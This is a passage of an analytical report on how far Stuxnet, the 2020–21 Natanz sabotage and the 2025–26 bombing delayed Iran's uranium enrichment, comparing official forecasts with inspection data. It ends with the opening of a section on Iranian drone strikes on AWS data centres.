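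The memo's list of machines left after the attack is harder to accept. It includes 820 IR-6s, although inspectors found only about 210 at Natanz and Fordow in late May. If an IR-6 produces about 5.25 SWU and the other models have the outputs used in this section, the machines on that list would do as much separative work as those the memo lists for the day before the explosion. The memo doesn't give the output assumed for each model, so the basis for its estimate of a two-month delay is unclear.

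JINSA also favoured the attack. In a summary of the memo *Explosion at Iranian Nuclear Plant Buys U.S. Time and Leverage*, Misztal, Ruhe and Cicurel urged the Biden administration to use the time gained from the attack and to publicly endorse Israel's freedom of action.

Albright and colleagues had the May inspection data and found a much smaller effect. Assuming a bomb needs 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, they estimated a minimum breakout time of 2.3 months, compared with 1.75 months without the explosion. The difference is a little over two weeks, although they call it one month. They noted that the actual breakout time after the explosion might be longer.

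The gain in breakout time did not last. Their estimate fell to one month by the end of August and three weeks by November, mainly because Iran had more 20% and 60% enriched uranium. The November estimate allows two weeks to set up the cascades for 20% feed and one week to enrich it, while the pilot plant takes about two weeks to enrich the 60% stock in parallel. By then, damage on the scale of the blackout would have added only about a week to breakout time. If half of the underground plant had still been out of action, enriching the 20% feed might have taken two weeks instead of one, bringing the total to four weeks.

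### What inspectors could no longer see

The blackout came seven weeks after the IAEA lost much of its access under the December 2020 law. Citing safety and security, Iran kept inspectors out of the area between the underground cascades for what the IAEA called "a limited period". Inspectors could still tell which cascades were receiving gas, but the agency's public reports gave no count of broken machines.

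A temporary arrangement was meant to limit gaps in the inspectors' records. Iran agreed to keep the agency's cameras and other equipment running and to store the recordings without handing them over, first for three months and then until 24 June. It never formally renewed the agreement. Inspectors couldn't service the equipment after 25 May, although the agency's standard limit between servicing visits is three months. Iran didn't let them replace the storage media until September, and even then not at the Karaj centrifuge workshop.

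Estimates of uranium production also became less certain. By late May inspectors had verified 93% of the LEU that Iran said it had made underground since mid-February. By the end of August they had verified only 39%, or 419 kg out of 1,083 kg of UF6. The rest is Iran's own estimate, so the output calculations above depend on it. Iran had some reason to exaggerate its recovery, but the number of cascades being fed, which inspectors checked themselves, supports a large rise in output.

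The loss of inspectors' access in February most affected the count of spare centrifuges. Albright and colleagues point out that the IAEA's record of IR-1s taken out of storage, which ended that month, would have shown how many the blackout destroyed. Without it, nobody outside Iran could tell how many spares were left to replace machines lost in another attack. Inspectors still lacked this access in 2024, when the IAEA (2024) again listed the checks that Iran no longer allowed.

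The IAEA may have a better count of the losses than it has published. Under Iran's basic safeguards agreement, it still monitors the cascade halls with cameras, and inspectors have to account for the traces of uranium in broken centrifuges. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency therefore usually knows how many machines leave the halls but seldom reports the number.

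## Official and expert forecasts of delay compared with what followed

Most of the widely quoted figures for the delay at Natanz date from the days or months after an attack, before anyone outside Iran could see how the plant was recovering. Some are for the delay in repairing a building, while others are for the delay in supplying new centrifuges or in building Iran's first bomb.

### Stuxnet

The common early figure of three to five years for Stuxnet's delay probably began as an estimate of the total time Iran still needed. In spring 2010, before researchers discovered the worm, US officials were saying that Iran was three to five years from being able to produce a nuclear weapon because of technical problems at Natanz, according to Jones. Years later, Rouhi and Glaser (2017), in *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*, both gave three to five years as the first estimate of how far Stuxnet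 had set Iran back, but neither names anyone who made that estimate.

Israeli officials mostly forecast when Iran could build a bomb. In January 2011 Meir Dagan, who had just retired as head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, said Iran would not be able to build one before 2015. He credited unspecified "measures" against the programme, according to Fox News' *Former Israeli spy chief*. *Stuxnet virus sets back Iran's clock* (Broad, Markoff and Sanger, 2011) reported that Dagan and Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, had separately said Iran's efforts were several years behind.

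The delay implied by Dagan's date depends on which earlier forecast it is compared with. Adler's *Nuke estimate may buy diplomacy more time* lists two from 2009. In June, Dagan had said that Iran would have a bomb by 2014 unless it ran into technical problems, which implies a delay of about one year. In November, Yossi Baidatz, an Israeli military intelligence officer, had said that Iran would have one by 2010, which implies a delay of about five years.

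Moshe Yaalon, Israel's strategic affairs minister, said in December 2010 that technical difficulties had pushed back Iran's timetable. Adler reports that he put a bomb "up to" three years away, while CBS News' *Israel: Three Years Until Iran Has Nuclear Bomb* reports "at least" three. According to CBS, earlier Israeli estimates ranged from one to three years, so Yaalon's three-year figure was at the top of that range.

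Outside government, Langner told a reporter that month that Iran would need two years "to get back on track", according to Katz's *Stuxnet virus set back Iran's nuclear program by 2 years*. Kaspersky Lab, a security company, thought the worm might have delayed Iran's progress towards a weapon by five years or more. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* repeats this estimate from Barzashka's paper, which disputes it.

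The best-known official estimate became public in June 2012, long after enrichment had recovered. Sanger (2012) reported in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that internal Obama administration estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years. Some experts inside and outside the government doubted the estimates.

### The 2020 explosion and the 2021 blackout

After the July 2020 explosion, most people agreed that it had delayed the supply of advanced centrifuges. Fassihi and colleagues reported that Iranian officials admitted to a setback of months. Outside experts expected a longer delay. Ray Takeyh of the Council on Foreign Relations cited estimates that Iran would need up to two more years to bring thousands of advanced centrifuges into use. Andrea Stricker, in The National Interest's *Bad News* (2020), expected Iran to need one to two years, "if not longer", to replace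 the lost inventory.

Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2020) expected a major setback to mass deployment "for years to come". They also predicted that a replacement building would take nearly as long to build as the original, which took from 2012 to 2016, according to Iran International. AP's *Blasts at Natanz site batter but don't break Iran nuclear pursuits* (2020) correctly forecast that the uranium stockpile would probably keep growing as before.

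The main estimate for the April 2021 blackout came from unnamed American and Israeli intelligence officials, who thought Iran could need at least nine months to return Natanz's production to its earlier level (Fassihi, Gladstone and Bergman, 2021, *Blackout Hits Iran Nuclear Site in What Appears to Be Israeli Sabotage*). The claim soon changed as others repeated it. Punja's *Power failure disrupts Iranian uranium enrichment activity at Natanz, sabotage suspected* changed "at least" nine months to "up to" nine. According to Tasnim News Agency's *Iran to Fix Natanz Site Damages Better than Before*, Salehi responded to reports that the attack had set back the country's "nuclear activities" by nine months, a much broader claim than one about a single plant's production.

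According to Baghishov's *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility continues to operate*, Salehi promised that more powerful machines would replace the damaged ones within days and that Natanz would soon have 50% more capacity than before. IRNA's *Iran's Envoy to IAEA* (2021) reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the same day that Iran had already replaced the damaged IR-1s. In IRNA's report, the 50% referred to the capacity of each new machine.

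### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares the main forecasts with what inspectors and satellite analysts later found. It also includes two forecasts of the delay from the blackout described earlier, one by Heinonen, the former IAEA official, and one by Misztal and Ruhe.

| Who and when | What was delayed | Forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langner, December 2010 | Getting "back on track" | 2 years | 31 cascades in use by February 2011, against 30 in May 2009 |
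| Dagan, January 2011 | A bomb | Not before 2015 | No bomb by 2015 |
| Kaspersky Lab | Progress towards a bomb | 5 years or more | Enough LEU for one bomb in August 2010, perhaps 1 to 4 months late |
| Obama administration, reported 2012 | Progress towards being able to build a bomb | 18 months to 2 years | As above; number of cascades restored in 17 to 21 months |
| Iranian officials, July 2020 | The nuclear programme | Months | Small temporary assembly hall after 9 months |
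| Takeyh, July 2020 | Thousands of advanced centrifuges in use | Up to 2 years | More than 3,000 installed by late 2022 |
| Albright and colleagues, July 2020 | Replacement building | Nearly 4 years | Unfinished after more than 5 years |
| Intelligence officials, April 2021 | Natanz's production | At least 9 months | Capacity restored in 3½ to 4½ months |
| Salehi, April 2021 | Replacing damaged machines | A few days | 20 cascades in use after 6 weeks, against 35 before |
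| Heinonen, April 2021 | Restoring capacity with new machines | About 6 months | Capacity restored in 3½ to 4½ months, mostly with old machines |
| Misztal and Ruhe, April 2021 | Breakout time | Almost 2 months longer | A little over 2 weeks longer in May |

Heinonen's forecast for the blackout was the closest, while the intelligence officials and Salehi were both wrong. Iran restored the plant's capacity in at most half the minimum time the officials had given. They would have been wrong even if they meant only the old IR-1s, because all but one of those cascades were back in use by late August. Salehi's replacements took months instead of days, and in November the plant's capacity was about 20% above its level before the blackout, well short of the promised 50%.

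Langner's forecast of two years was wrong if he was counting from the interview, since Iran passed its old number of cascades about two months later. Recovery took 17 to 21 months from May 2009, when the number began to fall. The Obama administration's estimate is close to that, so it may describe how long the plant took to recover, but Sanger doesn't report how officials arrived at it.

It is very hard to believe that Stuxnet delayed Iran's first bomb's worth of enriched uranium by 18 months to two years. Iran had made enough low-enriched uranium for one bomb, about 2,800 kg, by August 2010. Without a two-year delay, it would have reached that amount in August 2008, but its whole stockpile that year was 839 kg, by Glaser's figures. A five-year delay, Kaspersky's figure, would put the date in 2005, two years before Iran began producing enriched uranium at the plant.

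Any delay that long must have been in something else. Sanger suggested in an interview for GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) that it may have been in developing better centrifuges, saying nobody will ever know whether Iran would otherwise have built far better ones.

The account Sanger got from officials is also hard to reconcile with the inspectors' counts. The officials described an attack a few weeks after the worm's discovery in 2010 that temporarily took out nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning. But the number of cascades in use barely changed that summer, and the large losses that inspectors recorded came the winter before. Iran could have lost and replaced the machines between inspections, or the officials could have got the date wrong.

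Nobody can properly test Dagan's forecast. Iran had no bomb in 2015, but that would also be true if sabotage had caused no delay and Iran had not tried to build one. US intelligence had concluded that Iran suspended major parts of its weapons work after 2003. Dagan also qualified the forecast within days, telling a parliamentary committee that Iran could shorten the time "in certain scenarios" (The Jerusalem Post, 2011).

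After the 2020 explosion, Iranian officials' forecasts were right only in that some assembly resumed within a year. Albright and colleagues came closest on the replacement building but were still too optimistic. The Institute for Science and International Security found that the tunnel complex meant to house the replacement was still not operating five months after the June 2025 war. Takeyh's two-year estimate can't be tested, because nobody knows when Iran would have installed thousands of advanced centrifuges without the explosion. Iran did so a little over two years after it, but many of those machines may have come from an old hidden stock.

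### Why the forecasts missed

Forecasters overestimated how long Iran would take to restore its centrifuges and underestimated how long it would take to replace the assembly centre. The difference arose in large part because Iran had spare centrifuges but no spare assembly centre. At the time of the blackout it had 10,000 or more IR-1s in storage, and this was publicly known. The Jerusalem Post's *The truth about the Natanz explosion impact revealed* puts the number at about 13,000.

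Iran's priorities also affected how long recovery took. It put most of the plant back to work within months of the blackout, but it chose to rebuild the assembly centre inside a mountain, which was slower than building another one on the surface. The temporary hall made this delay easier for Iran to accept.

Some forecasts also measured the damage against a facility's full capacity. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran's spokesman said the destroyed assembly centre had been running below full capacity because of the 2015 deal's limits. Likewise, many of the machines that broke during the Stuxnet attack were in cascades producing nothing.

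A forecast of a plant's repair time can also leave out equipment its owner is adding, such as the advanced cascades Iran had planned before the blackout.

Fear of further sabotage can add to the delay. After the blackout, Iran searched Natanz for surveillance devices and checked workers' backgrounds, which slowed enrichment, according to an intelligence official cited in The Times of Israel's *Post-blast security measures at Natanz slowing down enrichment* (2021). By Sanger's account, during the Stuxnet attacks Iran shut down whole cascades when a few machines failed and posted people in the plant to radio back what they saw. Such precautions can reduce output more than the broken machines do, and an attacker can hardly predict them.

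Some disagreements are only about what "set back" means. Barzashka wrote that there was evidently "no setback" while Stuxnet was supposedly breaking centrifuges, because the plant's performance kept improving. But she allowed that it might have improved faster without the worm, so someone who defines a setback as slower growth could accept all her evidence and disagree with her conclusion. Analysts who disagreed in 2020 could likewise both have been right. The Strategist's *What caused the explosion at a nuclear facility in central Iran?* notes that some estimated a delay of more than a year, while others saw little immediate effect on enrichment.

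Estimates of when Iran would get a bomb also reflect several causes of delay. The Washington Times (2011) reported that in January 2011 US intelligence analysts cited Iran's trouble acquiring equipment for more centrifuges. Part of any delay they saw was therefore due to sanctions and export controls.

### Who gained from large or small numbers

Attackers have reasons to give long estimates of delay. Sanger reports that the United States worked with Israel on Stuxnet partly to dissuade it from bombing Iran, which required the Israelis to believe that the worm was working. Dagan strongly opposed an Israeli strike, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Mossad Playing a New Iran Game* (2011), and a distant date for an Iranian bomb made a strike seem less urgent. Shavit's *Controversy over Meir Dagan's 2015 Prediction on Iran Nukes* (2011) reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu thought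 Dagan's forecast had undermined diplomacy against Iran.

In 2021 the intelligence officials said that the operation was meant to weaken Iran's position in talks on reviving the nuclear deal, according to Ynetnews' *It could take 'at least 9 months' to restore Natanz nuclear facility* (2021). A long repair estimate served that aim whether or not it was accurate. Iran had the opposite interest. The day before the blackout, Salehi put the country's enrichment capacity at 16,500 SWU, according to MEMRI (2021), a third more than Albright and colleagues estimated for that November.

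Commentators can have a stake too, since a security company like Kaspersky benefits when malware looks powerful. None of this proves that anyone lied. Iran did admit to serious damage in 2020, but only after satellite images had made its first account hard to maintain.

### How to read a new claim

When a forecast of delay from sabotage refers to the time needed for repairs, the programme usually loses far fewer months of output than the forecast suggests. A plant that stops completely and then recovers at a steady rate over nine months loses four and a half months of output. Even if the intelligence officials had been right about the blackout, then, their figure of nine months would have overstated the lost production by about a factor of two. Iran actually lost between six weeks and two months of output, roughly a sixth to a quarter of that figure.

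The delay also depends on whether the owner has working spares and whether the damaged part was limiting the programme. If there are plenty of spares, a forecast based on the time needed to make new machines will be too long. Natanz suggests that a forecast of a year or two may be too short for a specialised building with no substitute, especially if the owner decides to rebuild somewhere safer.

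A forecast about a final goal, such as a bomb, should give the date the speaker expected before the attack as well as the new one. Without the earlier date, the length of the delay is unclear. Dagan's date of 2015, for example, implies a delay of anywhere from one to five years. The phrase "at least a year" also gives little idea of how long the delay will be, because it is still true if the work takes five.

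The most useful claims include a deadline and something outsiders can count. Salehi did not keep his promise to replace the damaged machines within days, but inspectors could check it six weeks later.

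## Whether the attacks slowed Iran's programme or sped it up

The damage from the three attacks lasted from a few weeks to several years, depending on what the attackers hit, but the programme as a whole kept growing. Before the open bombing of June 2025, Iran was enriching uranium roughly nine times as fast as before Stuxnet, and to a level close to weapon grade. Analysts disagree about whether the sabotage held that growth back, made no lasting difference or helped to cause it.

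### The record from 2008 to 2025

A kilogram of 60% uranium takes almost 30 times as much enrichment work as a kilogram of 3.5% uranium, so the weight of Iran's stock is a poor measure of its enrichment progress. The table therefore gives the separative work used to make the stock. The 2008 and 2013 figures are conversions of the kilograms in Glaser's article for the Cato Institute. The 2025 figure adds two totals from Goldston, a physicist who worked from the IAEA's May 2025 report. Most of the other entries are rough conversions of inspectors' data.

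| Date | Main event since the row above | Capacity (SWU a year) | Work stored in enriched uranium (SWU) | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | | 2,700 | 2,400 | under 5% |
| October 2010 | **Stuxnet** | 3,500 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 2013 | Iran doubled its number of IR-1s | up to 14,000 | 24,000 | 20% |
| Early 2016 | **The 2015 nuclear deal** took effect | 4,000–4,600 | under 1,000 | 3.67% |
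| November 2019 | The US left the deal; Iran began to breach it | 6,200 | 1,700 | 4.5% |
| November 2021 | **Assembly hall explosion; blackout** | 12,400 | 20,000 | 60% |
| May 2025 | Iran installed more advanced centrifuges | about 25,000 | 110,000 | 60% |

The 2013 capacity assumes that every installed IR-1 was running, but some were not. Glaser calls the 2013 quantity a stockpile, but it appears to be the plant's total output since it opened. The 2025 capacity is an average since late 2021, calculated from how fast the stockpile grew. The 2025 figure is plausible because Iran was by then running thousands of advanced centrifuges at two underground plants, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's recorded discussion *X space on Iran December 2025* (2025).

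Capacity was higher after each attack than before it. The only fall came from the nuclear deal. Even in November 2021, three and a half years after the United States had left the deal, Iran's stock contained less enrichment work than Iran had done by 2013. By that measure the deal put Iran back at least eight years, while the sabotage cost it months of output. (The 2021 stock was more dangerous than the comparison suggests, since Iran had enriched part of it to 20% and 60%.)

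### The case that sabotage backfired

Barzashka argued in 2013 that Stuxnet had left Iran better off. She thought it damaged the programme without crippling it, which made the Iranians more careful. Infosecurity Magazine quotes her as saying that the worm made later cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear sites harder, and that the world, believing Iran had suffered a major setback, left it "to progress quietly". Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013) adds her point that the worm revealed weaknesses Iran would otherwise not have known about.

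Glaser's version relies more on Iran's motives. He cites Trita Parsi, then president of the National Iranian American Council, who had interviewed Iranian officials and concluded that Iran was deliberately expanding its programme to show that pressure without concessions would fail. Glaser also counts Iran's later cyberattacks on American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco among Stuxnet's harmful consequences.

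After the 2020 explosion, Rouhi argued that sabotage weakened President Hassan Rouhani's side of Iran's nuclear debate. Rouhani wanted to stay within the legal framework of the nuclear deal, and many of the steps Iran had taken beyond the deal's limits were easy to reverse. Within days of the explosion, a member of parliament blamed it on spying by IAEA inspectors. Rouhi expected hardliners to demand less cooperation with the agency and a faster programme, and expected Iran to move its most sensitive work underground.

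Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reached a similar view a week after the 2021 blackout, in an article reposted by Almendron. He noted that Iran was building a new underground assembly site and had announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%. He also cited a study by Richard Maher, another political scientist, which found that the overall effect of cyberattacks, assassinations and disrupted supply chains had been "limited and short-lived".

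Miller was less sure than Rouhi that sabotage would harm diplomacy. He cited research by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, who found that countries often strike non-proliferation deals when the state seeking a bomb is close to having one, because both sides then feel more urgency. By that reasoning, even Iran's escalation might have helped the talks to revive the 2015 deal. The talks later stalled without an agreement.

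### The case that it bought time

The people who ordered Stuxnet were weighing it against other options, including an Israeli air strike. According to Aanonsen, President George W. Bush faced a choice between supporting such a strike and continuing with diplomacy that might not reassure Israel. Bush asked for a third option. President Obama later told aides that if the operation failed, there would be no time for sanctions and diplomacy to work, and Israel might attack.

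If the attacks were meant to hold off an Israeli strike, what Israel's leaders believed about the damage matters more than how many centrifuges broke. Israel did not bomb Iran's enrichment plants until 2025, which is consistent with the attacks having delayed a strike. But American opposition and doubts within Israel's security services would also explain the wait, and both existed independently of Stuxnet.

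A more common claim is that the worm slowed enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach a deal. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, a 2015 opinion article by Jeff Landale and Sascha Meinrath in the Christian Science Monitor, finds strong reasons to believe this, but adds that nobody will know whether the delay was meaningful until governments declassify the documents. The inspectors' data make the claim doubtful. Stuxnet delayed Iran's production of its first bomb's worth of LEU by perhaps one to four months in 2010, while Iran and six world powers didn't reach even an interim agreement until November 2013. By early 2013 Iran had produced more than two and a half times as much LEU as it had by October 2010.

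The third argument, made by Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025) in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, is that because the worm hid itself, Iran's leaders blamed the failures on incompetence, dismissed scientists and came to doubt that the programme would ever succeed. The paper argues that this doubt made a deal more attractive. It notes that Iran showed little interest in negotiating limits before 2007, that secret contacts with the Obama administration were progressing by late 2010, and that formal talks led to the 2015 deal.

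Glaser disputes that the sabotage pushed Iran to negotiate. In 2003, when Iran had only 164 centrifuges running, it sent the Bush administration an offer, through the Swiss embassy, to accept intrusive inspections in exchange for an end to American hostility. Glaser also sees no sign that broken centrifuges motivated Iran's 2010 agreement with Turkey and Brazil to ship low-enriched uranium abroad.

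The 2010 agreement is ambiguous evidence. It came after the heaviest centrifuge losses and shortly before researchers exposed the worm, when Iran's doubts should have been greatest if Vićić and colleagues are right. But Iran's other behaviour fits their account badly. It began enriching to 20% in February 2010, just after disconnecting centrifuges in 11 cascades, which was an odd time to attempt something more ambitious if its leaders had lost faith in their engineers. Most of the negotiation also took place after 2010, when Iran knew why its machines had failed. Vićić and colleagues reply that the talks had their own momentum by then, but a European oil embargo in 2012 and Rouhani's election in 2013 explain the talks' success at least as well.

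### Other causes of the growth after 2018

Iran's post-2018 expansion began before the sabotage resumed. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, responded by ordering the atomic energy agency to prepare for a large increase in capacity "without delay", and two days later Iran opened the assembly centre at Natanz, according to Rouhi. By November 2019, eight months before the explosion, capacity had risen by more than a third.

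Miller thinks this acceleration prompted Israel to return to sabotage. If so, attacks would tend to come just before periods of rapid growth even if they did nothing to cause it, because a saboteur strikes when a programme is already speeding up. Someone who looked only at the dates could easily mistake this pattern for evidence that the attacks backfired.

The law Iran passed in December 2020 is fair evidence that Israel's covert campaign as a whole backfired. Assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work, near Tehran on 27 November 2020, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days parliament passed the law, which required 20% enrichment and 1,000 IR-6 centrifuges and ended the IAEA's extra monitoring. It included much of what Rouhi had predicted in July. Members of parliament had been working on the bill before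 the killing, and American sanctions gave them a reason for it, but the killing probably sped its passage. The law is much weaker evidence about the explosion at Natanz, because Iran passed nothing of the kind in the almost five months between the explosion and the killing.

Iran's move to 60% enrichment, announced two days after the blackout, is the best evidence that the sabotage backfired. But Khamenei had already said in February that Iran might enrich to 60% if it needed to, so the blackout probably affected the timing more than the decision itself. Iran might have gone to 60% within the year anyway, perhaps to gain leverage when the talks in Vienna stalled, but it might also have stayed at 20%.

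The 60% material became the most important part of Iran's programme. Goldston estimates that it held half of all the enrichment work stored in Iran's uranium in May 2025. If the blackout caused the switch to 60% enrichment, it prevented about two months of output in 2021 but also helped create the stock that now worries governments most.

The evidence that sabotage pushed Iran towards better machines is weaker. Iran had installed about 1,000 IR-2ms by 2013, and it had told the IAEA about most of the advanced cascades of 2021 before the blackout. Sabotage more clearly led Iran to tighten security and build deeper sites. Iran announced the move into the mountain after the 2020 explosion and said it was for protection.

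No attack caused a lasting fall in Iran's enrichment capacity, though the nuclear deal caused a large one. The growth of 2018 to 2020 had a cause other than sabotage. The data can't show how fast capacity would have grown without the attacks. Capacity doubled between November 2019 and November 2021, a period that included two attacks on Natanz and one on the Karaj workshop. In the years from then to 2025, when no comparable attack on Natanz became public, it averaged about twice its November 2021 level. Growth at that pace both with and without sabotage makes a strong effect in either direction unlikely, but the attacks could still have delayed or accelerated the programme by several months.

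### A model of attacks that stop working

Vićić and colleagues also formally model why a state would continue sabotage that no longer benefits it. One state threatens sanctions to make another abandon a programme. The second state doesn't know its own chance of success and judges it by how well the work is going. A hidden attack makes the work look worse than it is. They assume that the attack destroys nothing, to isolate its effect on beliefs.

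As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the target would give up if it thought its chance of success was below 30%, because the programme would then not be worth the sanctions. Suppose also that a hidden attack halves the apparent chance, and that the target knows some rivals can carry out such an attack and others can't.

If the target thinks its rival is equally likely to be able or unable to sabotage its programme, an apparent 20% chance of success might really be 20% or 40%, which averages 30%. So the target gives up whenever the apparent chance is below 20%. Under attack, that includes every programme with a real chance of up to 40%, so the attacker gets the target to abandon some fairly promising programmes.

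If the target is certain that its rival is attacking, it doubles its apparent chance of success to correct for the sabotage. It gives up when the apparent chance is below 15%, which means a real chance below 30%, just as it would if hidden attacks did not exist. The attacker gains nothing and still has to pay for the operation. But if it stopped, the target would go on doubling the apparent chance and would give up only if its real chance was below 15%. The attacker is therefore worse off than if it had never had the capability. It would gain by publicly giving the capability up, but nobody would believe it had done so.

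It follows that a state should keep such a capability secret, and that a state without one suffers if others think it has one. In the example with equal odds, a rival that can't attack faces a target that gives up only below 20%, instead of below 30%.

Vićić and colleagues think that Stuxnet's exposure made Iran more certain when it suspected sabotage. Iran was quick to suspect it in 2020 and 2021, and the 2021 blackout at Natanz did not soften its position in the nuclear talks. Foreign Minister Zarif said the blackout would strengthen Iran's bargaining position. Vićić and colleagues also discuss North Korea, whose missile tests often failed and whose leader reportedly ordered a search for saboteurs, but they acknowledge that it is very uncertain whether the United States ever attacked those missiles.

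The 2020 and 2021 attacks are a poor test of the model, though. The model requires an attack to stay hidden, so that the target blames its own incompetence, but engineers would soon recognise a wrecked hall as sabotage. Any delay these attacks caused came from destroying equipment, which the model leaves out. The model also gives the target only two choices, to go on or to give up, whereas Iran chose to accept limits in 2015 and to speed up in 2021. It explains well why exposure reduced Stuxnet's value, but it can't be used to judge whether the attacks on Natanz after 2010 were worth making.

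### Open bombing in 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran's nuclear sites, military forces and scientists. The United States joined by striking the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Officials then disagreed about how long the attacks had delayed Iran's programme, much as they had after the sabotage.

An early American assessment, attributed in the press to the Defense Intelligence Agency, estimated that the American strikes had set Iran's programme back by a few months. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to this assessment, Iran's centrifuges were largely intact and Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium before the strikes. NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) quotes President Trump as saying that Iran is "not going to have enrichment".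 The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could have some cascades running again within months. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman put the delay at one to two years. *Will Iran Get the Bomb?*, an analysis for the British defence think tank RUSI, noted that American and even Israeli intelligence assessments were more conservative than the White House's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme.

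The most useful later estimate appeared in May 2026 in a Reuters story published by the Miami Herald, *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*. It is useful because it gives the earlier forecast as well as the new one. Before the strikes, US agencies thought Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium and build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, a delay of about six months.

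These estimates measured different things. For enrichment, "a few months" has proved far too short. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that outsiders knew to be operating. In satellite images, the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw almost no attempt to repair the three bombed complexes, and at Natanz Iran had not replaced the destroyed transformers and generators. Five months after the war, the Institute for Science and International Security judged that Iran could not enrich uranium in any significant way. For the time needed to build one bomb, however, "a few months" is close to what US agencies still believed almost a year later.

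The second war, which began on 28 February 2026, barely changed that estimate. American attacks concentrated on conventional forces, Iran's leaders and its arms industry, though Israel hit nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst quoted by the Miami Herald, said that Iran still had all its nuclear material as far as anyone knew, probably in underground sites too deep for American bombs. A truce in April did not last, and American strikes had resumed by July.

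The Herald's sources acknowledge that Iran may be further back than the estimate implies. Israel killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and Albright thinks this has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. He says that bombing can destroy know-how, though not knowledge.

### Why months without enrichment bought so little time

If Iran has enriched nothing since the June 2025 bombing, by November 2026 it had lost about 35,000 SWU of output, based on its average rate over the previous few years. It lost about 1,600 SWU from the April 2021 blackout. The loss from the bombing was therefore about twenty times as large, and it is still growing.

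The difference lies mostly in what Iran had left after each attack. After Stuxnet, it had idle machines in the next hall. After the blackout, it had thousands of machines in storage, a second plant at Fordow and a pilot plant that could start enriching uranium to 60% within a week. The 2025 campaign hit both underground plants, the centrifuge workshops and the plants that supply the feed gas within 12 days. Each of these had helped Iran cope with the loss of another. The attackers also returned, which they could do because bombing did not depend on secrecy.

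However, nobody can show that the campaign destroyed Iran's enriched uranium. Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, which the IAEA considers enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Goldston calculates that enriching all of it to 90% would take only 564 SWU, about 1% of the work already done on it. (The figure of about 3% given earlier for this last step assumes that operators strip the waste more thoroughly.) A single cascade of 174 IR-6s would do that much work in about seven months, so the loss of tens of thousands of centrifuge-years of work matters little to the programme.

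So the time Iran needed to make a bomb came to depend very little on its plants' output. In 2010, when Iran had only low-enriched uranium, destroying all its cascades would have delayed a bomb by as long as they took to rebuild. By 2025 that was no longer true, largely because of the 60% enrichment that followed the blackout. The Reuters story likewise concludes that a significant further delay might require destroying or removing the uranium stock. American officials considered sending ground forces to Isfahan to get it.

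Bombing has not made Iran more willing to negotiate so far, either. Vićić and colleagues point out that the 2025 strikes did far more damage than Stuxnet, and that Iran's foreign minister afterwards rejected American terms and said Iran could not stop enriching. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that in July 2026 American analysts still expected no softening of Iran's position. This fits the backfire argument, though a government at war has many reasons to refuse terms.

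### What nobody outside Iran knows

Iran has not let IAEA inspectors into any of the bombed sites since June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026, in which the agency's main concern is a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA does not know exactly where it is, what state it is in or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, where the agency thinks a significant part of the uranium enriched to 60% was stored.

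In the same report, the IAEA urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). A week later, Murphy (2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power reactor. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the IAEA's board that the agency had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

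The tunnels south of Natanz, which analysts call Pickaxe Mountain, are the other large unknown. Iran began them to replace the assembly hall it lost in 2020. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) found that work there had increased, and cites reports that Israeli intelligence told the United States that Iran had moved centrifuges and parts into the mountain in the autumn of 2025. In July 2026 Trump said that the United States might soon strike it. If the Israeli report is right, the tunnels Iran dug because of covert sabotage now hold some of the equipment that survived the bombing.

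Any count of the surviving centrifuges is a guess, partly because Iran's total was uncertain even before the war. Inspectors lost track of its spares in February 2021, and Iran could have built many more since. After the blackout, inspectors could still enter the halls, where they found 20 cascades running. Since June 2025, outsiders have relied on satellite images, which don't show the inside of tunnels, and on intelligence estimates whose evidence is secret.

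## What damage to commercial data centres and models of lost compute show

The war began on 28 February 2026, and on 1 and 2 March Iranian drones damaged Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. AWS is the world's largest cloud-computing provider. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

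Although the strikes' stated aim was unrelated to slowing AI, they are the most direct evidence available on how long large data centres take to recover from physical damage. No country has ever lost most of its AI chips, so the only evidence about such a loss comes from models.

### What the drones damaged

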